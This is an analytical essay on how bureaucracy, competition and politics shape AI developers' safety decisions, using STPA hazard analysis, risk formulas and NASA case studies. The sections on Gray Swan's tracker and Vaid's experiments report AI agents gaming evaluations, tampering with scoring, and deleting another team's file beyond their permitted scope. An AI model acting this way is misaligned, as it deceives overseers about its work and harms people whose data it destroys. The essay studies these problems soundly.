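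Krasner also disputed Allison's evidence. Quarrels between agencies account for only about five days of the ten-day delay before a spy plane found the missiles. A flight on 9 October failed because the engine cut out, and bad weather then caused further delay. The Air Force's pessimism about a small air strike may not have decided Kennedy's choice of a blockade either. He did not want people to compare the United States with Japan at Pearl Harbor, and a blockade left him free to bomb later.

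The head of an AI company has similar power. A chief executive who hires the head of safety, sets the testers' budget and decides who attends the launch meeting largely determines the outcome when the safety and product teams bargain. Krasner worried that talk of bureaucracy gives leaders an excuse for their failures, so an executive who blames "the release process" for a bad launch should have to say who designed that process.

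But Krasner conceded that bureaucracies can decide matters that a leader pays no attention to, and that a leader in a hurry may have to accept the options on offer. He also found Allison more convincing on how officials carry out decisions. Kennedy followed the blockade closely and ordered the Navy to move it nearer to Cuba, but Allison's evidence suggests that the Navy did not do so. The Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before Kennedy knew it had found any. In the Megaspeed case, President Trump reportedly approved action three times before the Commerce Department listed the company. Similarly, a chief executive may choose a product's launch date but probably won't read 200 pages of rules for chatbots. Krasner's objection therefore works best for the few decisions a leader makes personally and supervises afterwards.

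In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) objected that Allison never made his assumptions clear. They classified models of policymaking by the number of decision makers, whether those decision makers share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison's models of procedures and bargaining can both describe imperfectly rational people with conflicting goals, so the same evidence may fit either.

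They also thought Allison had made the rational model too easy to beat by leaving out uncertainty and the way opponents react to each other. In one of their examples, the United States decides whether to inspect Cuba for Soviet missiles. If the Americans inspect closely, the Soviet Union does better not to send missiles. If there are no missiles, the Americans would rather save the cost of inspecting, but if they stop, the Soviet Union wants to send them. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so each does best by being unpredictable. The same could apply to a government that inspects AI developers strictly one year and loosely the next. Observers might blame the change on a struggle between departments, even though a single rational planner would have done the same.

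Bendor and Hammond nevertheless thought Allison's instincts were right, and wanted clearer versions of his models. Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, derives a specific hypothesis from bureaucratic politics. He suggests that agencies founded to promote an idea face a trade-off between surviving and thriving, and that isolation from other agencies helps them survive. If this holds inside AI companies, a safety team kept apart from the product teams should last longer but change fewer launches. Researchers could test that prediction, and it might turn out to be false.

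### Comparisons that could separate the causes

The simplest way to separate competition from internal causes is to compare companies facing the same choice. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, while OpenAI made a deal with it. They had the same buyer and many of the same rivals, so if the Pentagon offered them similar terms, competition alone can't explain the difference. But companies in the same market don't always face equal competitive pressure, as Google's early fears for its search business showed.

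Another method is to follow one company through a change of leadership or structure. A company might test its models for six weeks under one chief executive and three weeks under the next. If a rival that kept its leaders went from six weeks to five over the same period, market competition probably accounts for one of the three lost weeks and the new chief executive for the other two. But boards often replace a chief executive because the company is falling behind, and testing might then have shrunk under anyone. A change caused by illness would be better evidence, because the illness has nothing to do with the company's performance.

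Researchers can also look for cases where competition changed but the organisation did not. The clearest example here is Google's response to ChatGPT, when largely the same executives who had refused to release a chatbot hurried one out. This is strong evidence that competition can overcome established caution, though fear of looking slow was part of the pressure.

Even perfect comparisons might not show what percentage of a decision was due to competition. In the race model with *μ* = 0.8, two teams with enmity 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.8. Doubling either the number of teams or the enmity lowers it to 0.4. Doubling both lowers it to 0.2, a fall of 0.6, but the separate falls add up to 0.8. There is no correct way to divide the 0.6 between the number of teams and the enmity. An analyst can still say how much safer the race would be with fewer teams or less enmity.

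### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Comparing companies' models might seem an easy way to test how much organisations matter. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries. One agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

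| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. These developers compete with one another and with xAI, so the difference may be that OpenAI is a more careful organisation than xAI, but these figures can't establish that. The cheating rates of two Google models differ by 55 percentage points, more than the 50 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Google looks much better than xAI if you choose Gemini 4 Neon and worse if you choose Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two Google models may differ because of their size, their age or the tasks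 they trained on, and the same factors could explain differences between companies' models.

The gap within Google could itself have an organisational cause. Perhaps a different team trained Flash, or Google tested it less because it was a cheaper product. To find out, we would need to know which tests Google ran on each model and who accepted the results.

Small differences in the table mean little, because a model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the text an agent reads. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers but says it pays for the public ones itself.

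An agent's circumstances can matter as much as its maker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute uses a different definition, counting cases where an agent goes outside a task's permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. Its rates are minimum estimates because they rely on an automated monitor that can miss cases.

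A fairer test would compare models of similar size and age and follow each developer through several releases. OpenAI's case comes close. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and its successor had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. If outside testers had measured both versions the same way, they could have seen how much OpenAI improved the model after its safety staff objected.

### How far each explanation goes

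Competition best explains why no leading developer has left the race and why companies tend to abandon promises that could make them fall behind. It is a poor guide to which tests a company will drop, whose objection can stop a launch, or which contract terms the company will refuse. The company's internal procedures and people are a better guide to those decisions.

The two explanations also differ in how much of the whole industry's behavior they explain. Other companies stepped in when Google held back its chatbot, and again when Anthropic refused the Pentagon. One company's restraint changes the industry's behavior mainly when others copy it, as AI21 copied OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, or when a law requires it.

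Internal disputes can also change the competition. A disagreement over safety led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI, which raised the number of competitors in the race model, *n*, by one.

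## Mapping organisational forces in a hazard analysis

A company can use the same safety research to hold back a dangerous model or to sell it sooner. If researchers find a way to make AI models follow instructions more reliably, fewer models will do harm by accident. But developers will also ship products faster, and someone can tell an obedient model to help build an unsafe one. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch concludes that whether any kind of technical safety work helps humanity depends on who uses it, and wants technical researchers to form "explicit social models of how their ideas are going to be applied".

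One reader objected online that hardly any human misuse of AI could be worse than a superintelligence that nobody controls, so progress on control is worth having even if some people abuse it. Another complained that researchers generally think their work will probably help, not that it certainly will. Both objections are fair, but they depend on guesses about what companies will do. A control method helps only if developers adopt it, and it helps less if having it makes them launch much earlier. A researcher who thinks uncontrolled AI is by far the largest danger therefore still needs a social model, though it can be rougher than the one Critch wants.

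In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) makes a similar case about the whole AI safety movement. The movement first developed ideas, then founded organisations, and now influences governments. Ngo argues that at this stage its mistakes can do as much harm as its successes do good, so its members need to understand the large forces that shape politics. One is bureaucracy, which Ngo describes as "optimized for minimizing how much you can blame any individual person". Ngo also thinks an agency with a simple veto over AI releases would need strong checks and balances, because many people fear concentrated power as much as dangerous AI.

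The comments on Ngo's talk show how easily this kind of thinking goes wrong. Ngo said that environmentalists had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and a reader replied that oil, gas and coal companies were already causing it. Another reader agreed with much of the talk but did not find it a compelling argument for its conclusion. Ngo had also said that Elon Musk wanted xAI to build a truth-seeking AI and decentralise control over information. After readers disputed this, Ngo conceded that he should have separated the group's public platform from his own view of what its members really wanted. A claim about "bureaucracy" or "Musk's side" is hard to check because it doesn't specify who can make which decision, or what they know at the time. Safety engineers have a method for recording these details.

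### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers traditionally looked for the causes of accidents in broken parts, so they estimated how often each component of a machine would fail and combined the results. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents that this approach misses. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut off its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. The engineers had set that part of the software to start running early to even out the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though no part had failed.

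Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and air traffic controllers enforce that limit by instructing pilots and watching the results. Her definition of control also includes regulation, workplace culture, insurance, courts and self-interest. Analysts can therefore use the same method to study a faulty sensor and a committee that is afraid to object.

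*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and lists four things that anyone controlling a process needs. For a committee that reviews AI releases, these would be a clear limit to enforce, the power to change what happens, a way to see what is happening, and an accurate understanding of how the process works. A committee that lacks any one of them can't do its job, however conscientious its members are.

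Dobbe uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of a government without adequate control. The authorities used a system that classified people by risk, and they wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. In Dobbe's analysis, officials acted on illegitimate data, did not understand what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguard to stop it. Better software alone would not have given those families a quick way to contest a decision.

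### Losses, hazards and who controls what

A *hazard analysis* is a structured search for the ways a system, including the people who run it, can reach a dangerous state. Leveson's version, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four stages. We can illustrate them with the hypothetical developer that launched a model after four of its six planned weeks of testing, this time adding a safety committee that can halt a release.

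In the first stage, the people with a stake in the system list the losses they want to prevent. Here these might be deaths outside the company and serious harm to customers. Next they identify hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A hazard should be something the system's designers can control. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers can't control the wind but can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. Likewise, an AI company can't control whether a terrorist wants its help, but it can control what it puts on sale. Its analysts might write down two hazards:

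- **H1:** Customers can use a model whose abilities exceed its safeguards.
- **H2:** Customers go on using a faulty model although a safer replacement is ready.

Reversing each hazard gives a rule to enforce. No model may go on sale until its safeguards match its abilities, and a safer replacement must reach customers promptly. Listing both rules prevents the analysts from treating every halt as safe, since a halt can delay a safer replacement. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because it hides the condition people need to prevent.

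In the second stage, analysts draw the *safety control structure*, the people, teams, rules and reports through which the organisation keeps the system within those limits. Orders run downwards in the drawing and information runs upwards. The company's structure might look like this:

| Body | What it can do | What it learns, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Demand documents and fine the company | Incident reports from the company, after the event |
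| Board | Appoint and dismiss the chief executive | A quarterly summary from the chief executive |
| Chief executive | Set the launch date and lift a halt | Progress reports from the product team, and the committee's advice |
| Safety committee | Order a halt | A two-page summary of the tests, written by the product team |
| Product team | Put the model on sale or withdraw it | Test results, customers' requests and news of rivals |
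| Test team | Choose and run the tests | The model's answers |

Drawing the structure can expose problems before any further analysis. In this company, the committee can stop a launch but learns about the tests from the team that wants to launch. The board depends on the chief executive for information about the chief executive's own decisions. The testers know the most about the model but have no authority to give orders.

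Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming, as readers of organisation charts tend to, that orders take effect. An arrow in their diagrams means only that someone has a way to give an order, and later stages of the analysis examine what happens if nobody gives it or nobody obeys. The diagram also helps a company choose between arrangements. If several people can each halt a launch, any one of them can act quickly, but each may assume that another will. A single chain of command makes responsibility clearer, but it is slower and depends on everyone in the middle.

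### Four ways to get a halt wrong

In the third stage, analysts take each order in the structure and look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. Someone can fail to give an order, give it when they shouldn't, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late. Leveson and Thomas say that no other kind of error is possible. For the order "halt the release", the analysts might record:

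| Error | Circumstances | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The committee does not order a halt | The model gives usable help with a biological weapon | H1 |
| The committee orders a halt | The new model repairs a serious fault in the one on sale | H2 |
| The committee orders a halt too late | Customers already have a model that failed a test | H1 |
| The chief executive lifts a halt too soon | Engineers have changed the model, but testers have not rechecked it | H1 |

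The circumstances must describe the model as it really is. "The committee wrongly thinks the model is harmless" doesn't belong in the table, because it is a possible reason for the error, and the analysts look for reasons in the fourth stage. They list an error even if another safeguard should catch it, because that safeguard may fail.

In the fourth stage, analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each error could happen. They work backwards from the error until they reach something the company could change. Bureaucracy, politics, ideology and reputation can all appear in these scenarios.

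**Politics can keep the committee from halting a launch.** The testers tell the committee that the model can help with a biological weapon. The committee's chair understands the result. But the chief executive has promised investors a launch this month, and will set the committee's budget next month. The chair asks for a stronger warning in the model's documentation and lets the launch go ahead. A rule requiring a halt after dangerous results would not solve this, because the chair could decide that the result wasn't dangerous enough. The company could instead let the board appoint the chair and set the committee's budget. Leveson and Thomas suggest a similar rule for engineering companies: someone other than the project manager decides whether a project has passed a checkpoint, and someone senior to the project manager settles any dispute.

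A committee may wrongly halt a model's release to protect the company's reputation. Suppose newspapers mocked the company last month because its chatbot insulted a celebrity. The new model makes one rude joke in testing, so the committee halts the release, even though the model no longer gives the bad advice about drug doses that the current one gives every day. The committee's members expect blame for a rude joke in a model they have just approved, but not for medical errors in a model that went on sale a year ago. They would find the halt harder to justify if the company made them compare the new model with the one customers already have and write down the harm of waiting.

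Bureaucracy can delay a decision to halt a launch until it is too late. In a hypothetical case, an alarming test result arrives on a Thursday, and the launch is on Monday. The review committee meets every other Wednesday, and its agenda closes a week in advance. The result misses the deadline for next week's meeting by a day, so the committee discusses it at the following one, 16 days after the launch. Nobody wanted the delay or tried to hide anything. If any member could halt a launch until the committee met, the company could keep its meeting schedule and still stop in time.

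**A halt lifted early for an ideological reason.** After the committee halts a model, engineers change it, and the testers need ten days to check the result. On the fifth day, a rival launches a similar product. The chief executive lifts the halt, sincerely believing that the rival is reckless and that the world is safer if people use the company's own model. Protecting the committee's budget would not prevent this. The company could agree, before it knows what rivals will do, which test results will end a halt, and have someone other than the chief executive judge whether the model has achieved them. But if the chief executive would have lifted the halt anyway to protect sales, the cause is competition, and changing people's beliefs about the rival would not help.

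Any of the four errors could have any of the four causes. The committee might also fail to order a halt because its checklist doesn't mention biology, because its members think the danger is science fiction, or because they fear a headline about the company's "bioweapon AI". A new line on the checklist would fix only the first of these. Recording the cause along with the error helps a company choose a remedy that addresses its problem.

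A halt can also be correct and timely but have no effect. For example, the sales team may have given ten large customers early access, or staff may keep using the model in-house because the company's rules define a release as a sale. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to find such cases, meant to help newcomers who get stuck and reviewers looking for gaps. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) summarises it as four possibilities to check: someone makes the wrong decision despite having correct information, someone makes the wrong decision because the information is bad, the right order never arrives, or it arrives but does not have the expected effect.

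### Duties without owners in published safety frameworks

Carlucci and colleagues tried these methods on a realistic AI company. They studied the risk that a developer loses control of AI agents that its own staff use for programming and research. They had no access to a real company, so they built a generic one from public documents, including the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's AI Act.

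Alongside the four-stage analysis, they used a related method designed for systems that exist only as a description. They turned the documents into a model with 21 rows. Each row records who makes a decision, what it affects, and what information comes back to that person or team. If the documents didn't provide one of these, the researchers marked it as absent instead of making a reasonable guess. They found about 50 places where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. Many of these concern technical safeguards, which the documents describe in some detail. The documents contain much less about who governs the safeguards, and they name nobody to carry out four important duties:

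- maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources a model may use, including any later expansion of its access
- assessing catastrophic risk from in-house use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model if confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for an imminent threat, 24 hours

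The same problem affects the rules that safeguards enforce. For example, the documents describe a mechanism that limits which commands an AI agent may run, but not who writes the list of permitted commands. Reviewers check individual changes to the company's code, but no one has the stated task of checking whether many small exceptions have added up to a much looser policy.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents let a senior safety executive widen a model's deployment by authorising temporary in-house use before a full audit is complete. The power to pull a model back exists, but the documents don't assign it to anyone in particular. This finding needs some qualification, because another row in the researchers' own model lets the same executive "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling up. The gap is clearest when a model that staff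 are already using starts behaving badly at night, because the documents don't establish who can switch it off.

The documents also omit what information the safety executive receives for both decisions. In Dobbe's terms, the executive has the power to act but no stated way to see what is happening. This omission could matter more than the missing names, because an executive who hears only from people who want to use the model will probably approve it.

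These are gaps in what companies publish, and Carlucci and colleagues don't assume they are also gaps in what companies do. OpenAI paused training and shelved a model in 2026, so someone there could evidently order a stop. The study's generic company is a composite, so the study doesn't establish that any particular developer has all these gaps. Its results are most useful as questions for a board or an auditor to ask a real company, such as who can withdraw a model tonight and how they would learn that they should. A company with a good answer could easily publish it.

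The four-stage analysis produced about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers reduced to roughly 30 types. Several are organisational. Slow procedures delay the right decision, the person who should act would suffer personally for doing so, or everyone assumes that the problem belongs to someone else. People may also overreact to an earlier incident, or get so used to false alarms that they ignore a real warning. These types cover bureaucratic and political forces well, but none describes a shared belief about rivals or about what AI will become. An analyst who relied on the list could therefore easily overlook the chief executive who lifts a halt out of conviction.

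### Checking whether the analysis is still true

A control structure that is accurate when analysts draw it can be wrong a year later. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers had decided in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert and could not contribute to an accident. Over the years, the catalyst's composition and manufacture changed, and it was involved in explosions at two of the company's plants. The engineers who designed a new plant still treated it as inert, and that plant later had a serious accident.

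Their remedy is to write down the assumptions on which safety depends and choose a warning sign for each, which they call a *leading indicator*. The AI company in the example might use these:

| Assumption | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The tests finish before launch | A rising share of tests is still running on launch day |
| The committee sees the testers' doubts | Testers report doubts that do not appear in the committee's papers |
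| The committee can object without paying for it | The committee's budget falls after it orders a halt |
| Exceptions to the rules are rare and temporary | Old exceptions remain in force, and new ones accumulate |

Indicators of this kind could catch the kind of normalisation of deviance that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, provided someone has the authority to act on them. Carlucci and colleagues add that safeguards can weaken together. Staff who want to work faster may ask for broader permissions, review code less carefully and turn off alarms that rarely detect a problem, all within the same few months. A company that relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses should therefore check all of them when any one weakens.

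### What limits the method

Two competent teams could analyse the same company and produce different results, because they have to judge where the system ends, who counts as being in control and which losses matter. Carlucci and colleagues chose six losses from the developer's point of view, including revenue and reputation but not deaths, which they regard as losses to society rather than to the company. That kept their analysis manageable, but a victim's family or a regulator would have drawn up a different list. The researchers also used a language model to suggest loss scenarios and a separate instance of it to group them, and they warn that this may have affected which scenarios they considered. The method makes such choices visible, so others can dispute them. A company that wanted more assurance could have two teams work separately and look closely at whatever only one of them found.

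Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA identified every accident scenario the others did and many more, at lower cost. In some cases, only STPA identified the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not heard about. These results are encouraging, but they come from people who developed and teach the method. A longer list of scenarios also doesn't prevent accidents unless the company acts on it. An AI developer could look for better evidence by checking its own records to see whether the analysis had changed a launch, a budget or a reporting line.

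The method also doesn't give the probability of each scenario. Analysts assume the worst possible outside conditions, which stops them from dismissing a danger as unlikely but leaves managers with a long, unranked list of scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues refused to rank their findings because developers don't publish how often things go wrong, and invented figures would have made the study look more exact than it was.

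Analysts who work from public documents face a further problem, because the documents describe how people are supposed to work. They may list a committee's meetings without showing that its chair is afraid of the chief executive. To find out such things, Leveson and Thomas interview managers, engineers and sometimes customers, promise them anonymity and let them steer the conversation. Their handbook combines the answers because they are not allowed to publish what individual companies told them. One common complaint is that project managers under pressure skip a checkpoint and assume the next phase will cover it.

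Companies understandably don't want their politics written down, because a document describing how the chief executive pressures the safety committee could embarrass both, reach a journalist or become evidence in a lawsuit. Analysts can reduce this risk by describing positions rather than the people who hold them. "The committee's budget depends on someone who benefits from an early launch" leads to the same remedy as "the chief executive bullies the chair", and it stays true when either of them leaves. Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing only summary figures and giving the full operational data to an auditor in confidence. They want to avoid helping attackers, but the same arrangement could protect frank accounts of who overruled whom.

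Confidentiality doesn't help if the person who commissions the analysis would lose power under its recommendations. A chief executive could tell the analysts to leave out the decision to lift a halt. The board could avoid this by commissioning the work itself, but the analysts should then examine the board as well, because in the example the board learns about the tests only from the chief executive it is supposed to supervise.

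## Putting organisational forces into calculations, simulations and exercises

A hazard analysis can identify hundreds of ways a company could cause an accident without showing managers which to deal with first. Ranking them requires an estimate of how likely each one is. Engineers have long made such estimates for nuclear plants, but they mostly counted equipment failures and the errors of individual operators. *Toward Monitoring Organizational Safety Indicators* (Pence, Mohaghegh and colleagues, 2014) cites International Atomic Energy Agency figures that suggest how much these estimates leave out. According to those figures, human error causes 80% of significant events at nuclear plants, and 70% of those errors come from organisational weaknesses such as poor training. Organisational weaknesses would then account for 56% of all significant events.

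### How management changes the chance of failure

Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, set out a way to include management in the calculation. SAM stands for System-Action-Management. Analysts begin with the physical system and estimate its chance of failure. They then add the decisions and actions that change that chance, and finally the management factors that make each action more or less likely, such as incentives, training, procedures and the way the organisation selects staff. In its simplest form, the calculation is

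P(failure | *M*) = Σ P(failure | *a*) × P(*a* | *M*).

Here *M* is a management arrangement, *a* is an action that people might take, and the vertical bar means "given". The analyst multiplies the chance of failure after each action by the chance that people take that action under this arrangement, then adds the results.

Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of failing badly after full testing and a 5% chance after shortened testing. The company is considering who should decide how long the tests last:

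| Who decides | Chance of shortened testing | Calculation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent authority | 10% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% | 1.4% |
| The product team | 60% | 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% | 3.4% |

The model and the tests are the same in both rows, but the risk more than doubles when the product team decides. The company could keep the product team in charge and improve its quick tests, so that shortened testing leaves a 3% risk instead of 5%. The total risk would be 2.2%, still well above the risk under the independent authority with the old tests.

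This calculation assumes that shortened testing is equally risky whoever shortens it. But a product team might drop the tests most likely to delay the launch. If its shortened testing leaves an 8% risk, the total risk rises to 5.2%. Analysts can avoid this mistake by defining actions more narrowly, for example as "skipped the biology tests" instead of "shortened testing".

The hardest number to estimate is the chance that people will take each action. Murphy and Paté-Cornell offer three models of how people form an intention. In an AI company, a rational manager would compare the gain from an early launch with the expected loss from a failure. A manager with bounded rationality might accept the first plan that seemed good enough. A manager who follows rules would do what the checklist requires. The choice of model affects the remedy, because changing the bonus might work for the rational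 manager but would do little for the one who follows rules.

They separately model whether people manage to carry out their intentions. Suppose the independent authority chooses shortened testing 10% of the time, and computer failures cut the tests short in 5% of the remaining cases. The chance of shortened testing is then 14.5%, and the risk of failure rises from 1.4% to about 1.6%.

### The space shuttle's heat tiles

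Paté-Cornell had already studied a real system this way. After the loss of Challenger, NASA invited her to analyse part of the space shuttle, and she chose the tiles that protected it from heat during re-entry. Stanford News reported that she expected NASA to "work to death on the cause of the previous disaster" and wanted to find the cause of the next one.

*Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1994) divided the shuttle's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each: that a tile would come off because of debris or a poor bond, that neighbouring tiles would also come off, that heat would burn through the exposed skin, and that a critical system underneath would then fail. A tile over the hydraulic lines therefore mattered more than an equally loose tile elsewhere.

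Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes how the researchers overlaid maps of debris damage from the first 33 shuttle flights and found a cluster under the right wing. Small pieces of foam insulation had been breaking off the external fuel tank where a fuel line was attached. The tiles gave each flight about a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, roughly a tenth of the shuttle's total risk. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the tile risk, so NASA could make its inspections more useful without inspecting more tiles.

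Paté-Cornell traced most of the risk to possible human error, often the result of management decisions. Tile technicians earned a little less than machinists, so experienced ones tended to move to other jobs. Those who stayed were under pressure to finish quickly, and at least one spat into the glue to make it cure faster, which could have weakened the bond. A poorly bonded tile could pass the standard pull test and still come off when debris hit it. Paté-Cornell learned this by going to the Kennedy Space Center and talking to the technicians, and could not have learned it from the formula.

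NASA received the report in December 1990 and acted on some of it. The agency raised the technicians' wages, and staff at Kennedy used the map of critical tiles to decide which to inspect first. But managers at the Johnson Space Center, who set the maintenance procedures, concluded that the study didn't justify changing them. NASA did not develop an effective way to test the bonds without damaging them, and astronauts still could not repair the heat shield in orbit.

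NASA also thought the estimated risk was too high and asked a contractor to redo the analysis. The contractor counted tiles that had come off in flight instead of weakly bonded tiles. Only one had come off in 68 flights, and the estimated risk fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more came off, the estimate rose back to about 1 in 1,000. A count of one is very weak evidence because, if tiles came off independently, it would be compatible with anything from one loss in about 12 flights to one in about 2,700. The weak bonds were a better warning sign because maintenance crews could find them before any tile was lost.

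On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after debris had struck its left wing at launch. The next day, NASA asked Paté-Cornell for a copy of the report, because it had lost its own. She had warned NASA about the foam on the tank twelve years earlier, but the study had not predicted this exact accident. The debris seems to have first hit the reinforced carbon on the wing's edge, which she had not examined.

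### When success makes an organisation less careful

The simplest form of the SAM formula assumes that people's habits do not change, but an independent authority may become more lenient when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that the chance of shortened testing starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points after each launch without an accident. By the sixth launch it is 60%, and the risk of an accident has grown from 1.4% to 3.4%. There is an 89% chance that the first five launches all go well, so the company will probably see no accidents while the risk is rising.

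*System dynamics*, a method Jay Forrester created at MIT in the 1950s, can describe changes like this. Analysts represent an organisation as quantities that build up or drain away, and write equations for how fast each one changes. *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005) gives a simple example in which one person out of 100 knows a piece of news. When *K* people know it, it reaches *K*(100 − *K*)/100 more people a month. The speed depends on how many people already know, so the same equation gives about one new person a month at first, 25 a month when half of them know, and about one a month again when almost everyone does.

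Leveson and colleagues built a much larger model of NASA's shuttle programme after the Columbia accident. They drew on accident reports, books about the agency, and interviews with current and former staff. In the model, when the programme meets its launch targets, managers expect more launches, which puts more pressure on staff. Success also makes managers complacent, so they give safety work less money and attention. Accidents usually take years to follow, so the cuts seem harmless at first, which encourages further cuts.

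The full model has nine linked parts, including the launch rate, the ageing of the shuttles, the skills of safety staff and how managers respond to incidents. After a simulated accident, concern for safety overtakes concern for performance, but only until the shuttle flies again. The risk falls slightly and then starts rising again. It rises fastest if managers fix only the fault that caused the last accident, such as loose foam, and not the underlying causes.

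The model also has a tipping point for contracting. Giving more work to contractors hardly changes the risk until NASA can no longer supervise them and fit their work together, and then the risk rises steeply. An AI company could reach a similar point by letting AI agents write more of its code. If its reviewers can check 100 changes a week, going from 60 changes to 90 does no harm. At 150, a third of the changes go unchecked, and the reviewers may start to rush the rest. A manager who had watched the increase from 60 to 90 would have no reason to expect trouble.

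### A safety authority that might lose its authority

After the Columbia shuttle accident, NASA planned an Independent Technical Authority, a group of respected engineers who would make safety decisions free of budget and schedule pressure. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) examined how the plan could fail. The authority might approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, decide too slowly, or decide well but have no effect. The researchers checked each part of the organisation for these four problems and listed 250 risks. About three-quarters of them corresponded to quantities in their simulation, so they could rank those risks by how strongly they responded to changes elsewhere.

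They then ran the simulation 200 times, varying the authority's starting conditions by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although its work slowly got worse as people came to see safety as a solved problem. In the rest, it did well at first and then collapsed. Too little money, staff or support made it less effective, and accidents followed. NASA then put more resources into safety, but by that time the authority had lost credibility, and its overworked staff issued large numbers of waivers, which allow flights despite an unmet requirement.

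The 75% figure depends on the 30% range that the researchers chose, and a wider range might have produced more collapses, so the figure does not estimate the probability that NASA's plan would work. An earlier run in which the authority reduced risk is also weak evidence for creating such an authority, because the researchers had assumed that it would bring better reporting and more powerful decision makers. The collapses are more informative because they show how an authority with the same formal powers can end up with no influence.

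The simulations also suggested that waivers are a poor warning sign, because they pile up only once risk is already rising fast, and that the number of incidents under investigation responds sooner. At first, staff investigate faster to keep up, but then they cut corners, their fixes get worse and more incidents follow. Dulac and colleagues thought one of the most promising signs was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, because employees know which jobs are prestigious.

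NASA later asked the same group to model the development of new spacecraft, and 44 NASA employees contributed. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) found that enforcing the schedule very aggressively changed the completion date by less than 2% but made the finished system much less safe. In the model, pressure exhausts staff, who then make mistakes and have to redo work. Giving safety a higher priority reduced costs, because engineers found problems early, when they were cheaper to fix. Putting highly respected people in safety jobs greatly improved safety, with little effect on cost or schedule.

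The finding that rushing gains so little time depends on the modellers' assumptions about how quickly people tire and how much work they then have to redo. An AI company could check the finding against its own records by comparing rushed projects with similar projects that had more time, looking at how long each took and how much work was redone.

### People playing companies and governments

The analyst has to decide in advance how a chief executive in a simulation will react to bad news, whereas a person playing the chief executive in an exercise decides on the spot and may do something no analyst had thought of.

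*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about possible futures for AI, in which people play companies and governments. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 sessions of the game over four years. In those sessions, races to develop AI made the game's world less stable, and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players also found it hard to reconcile the interests of companies with those of their countries.

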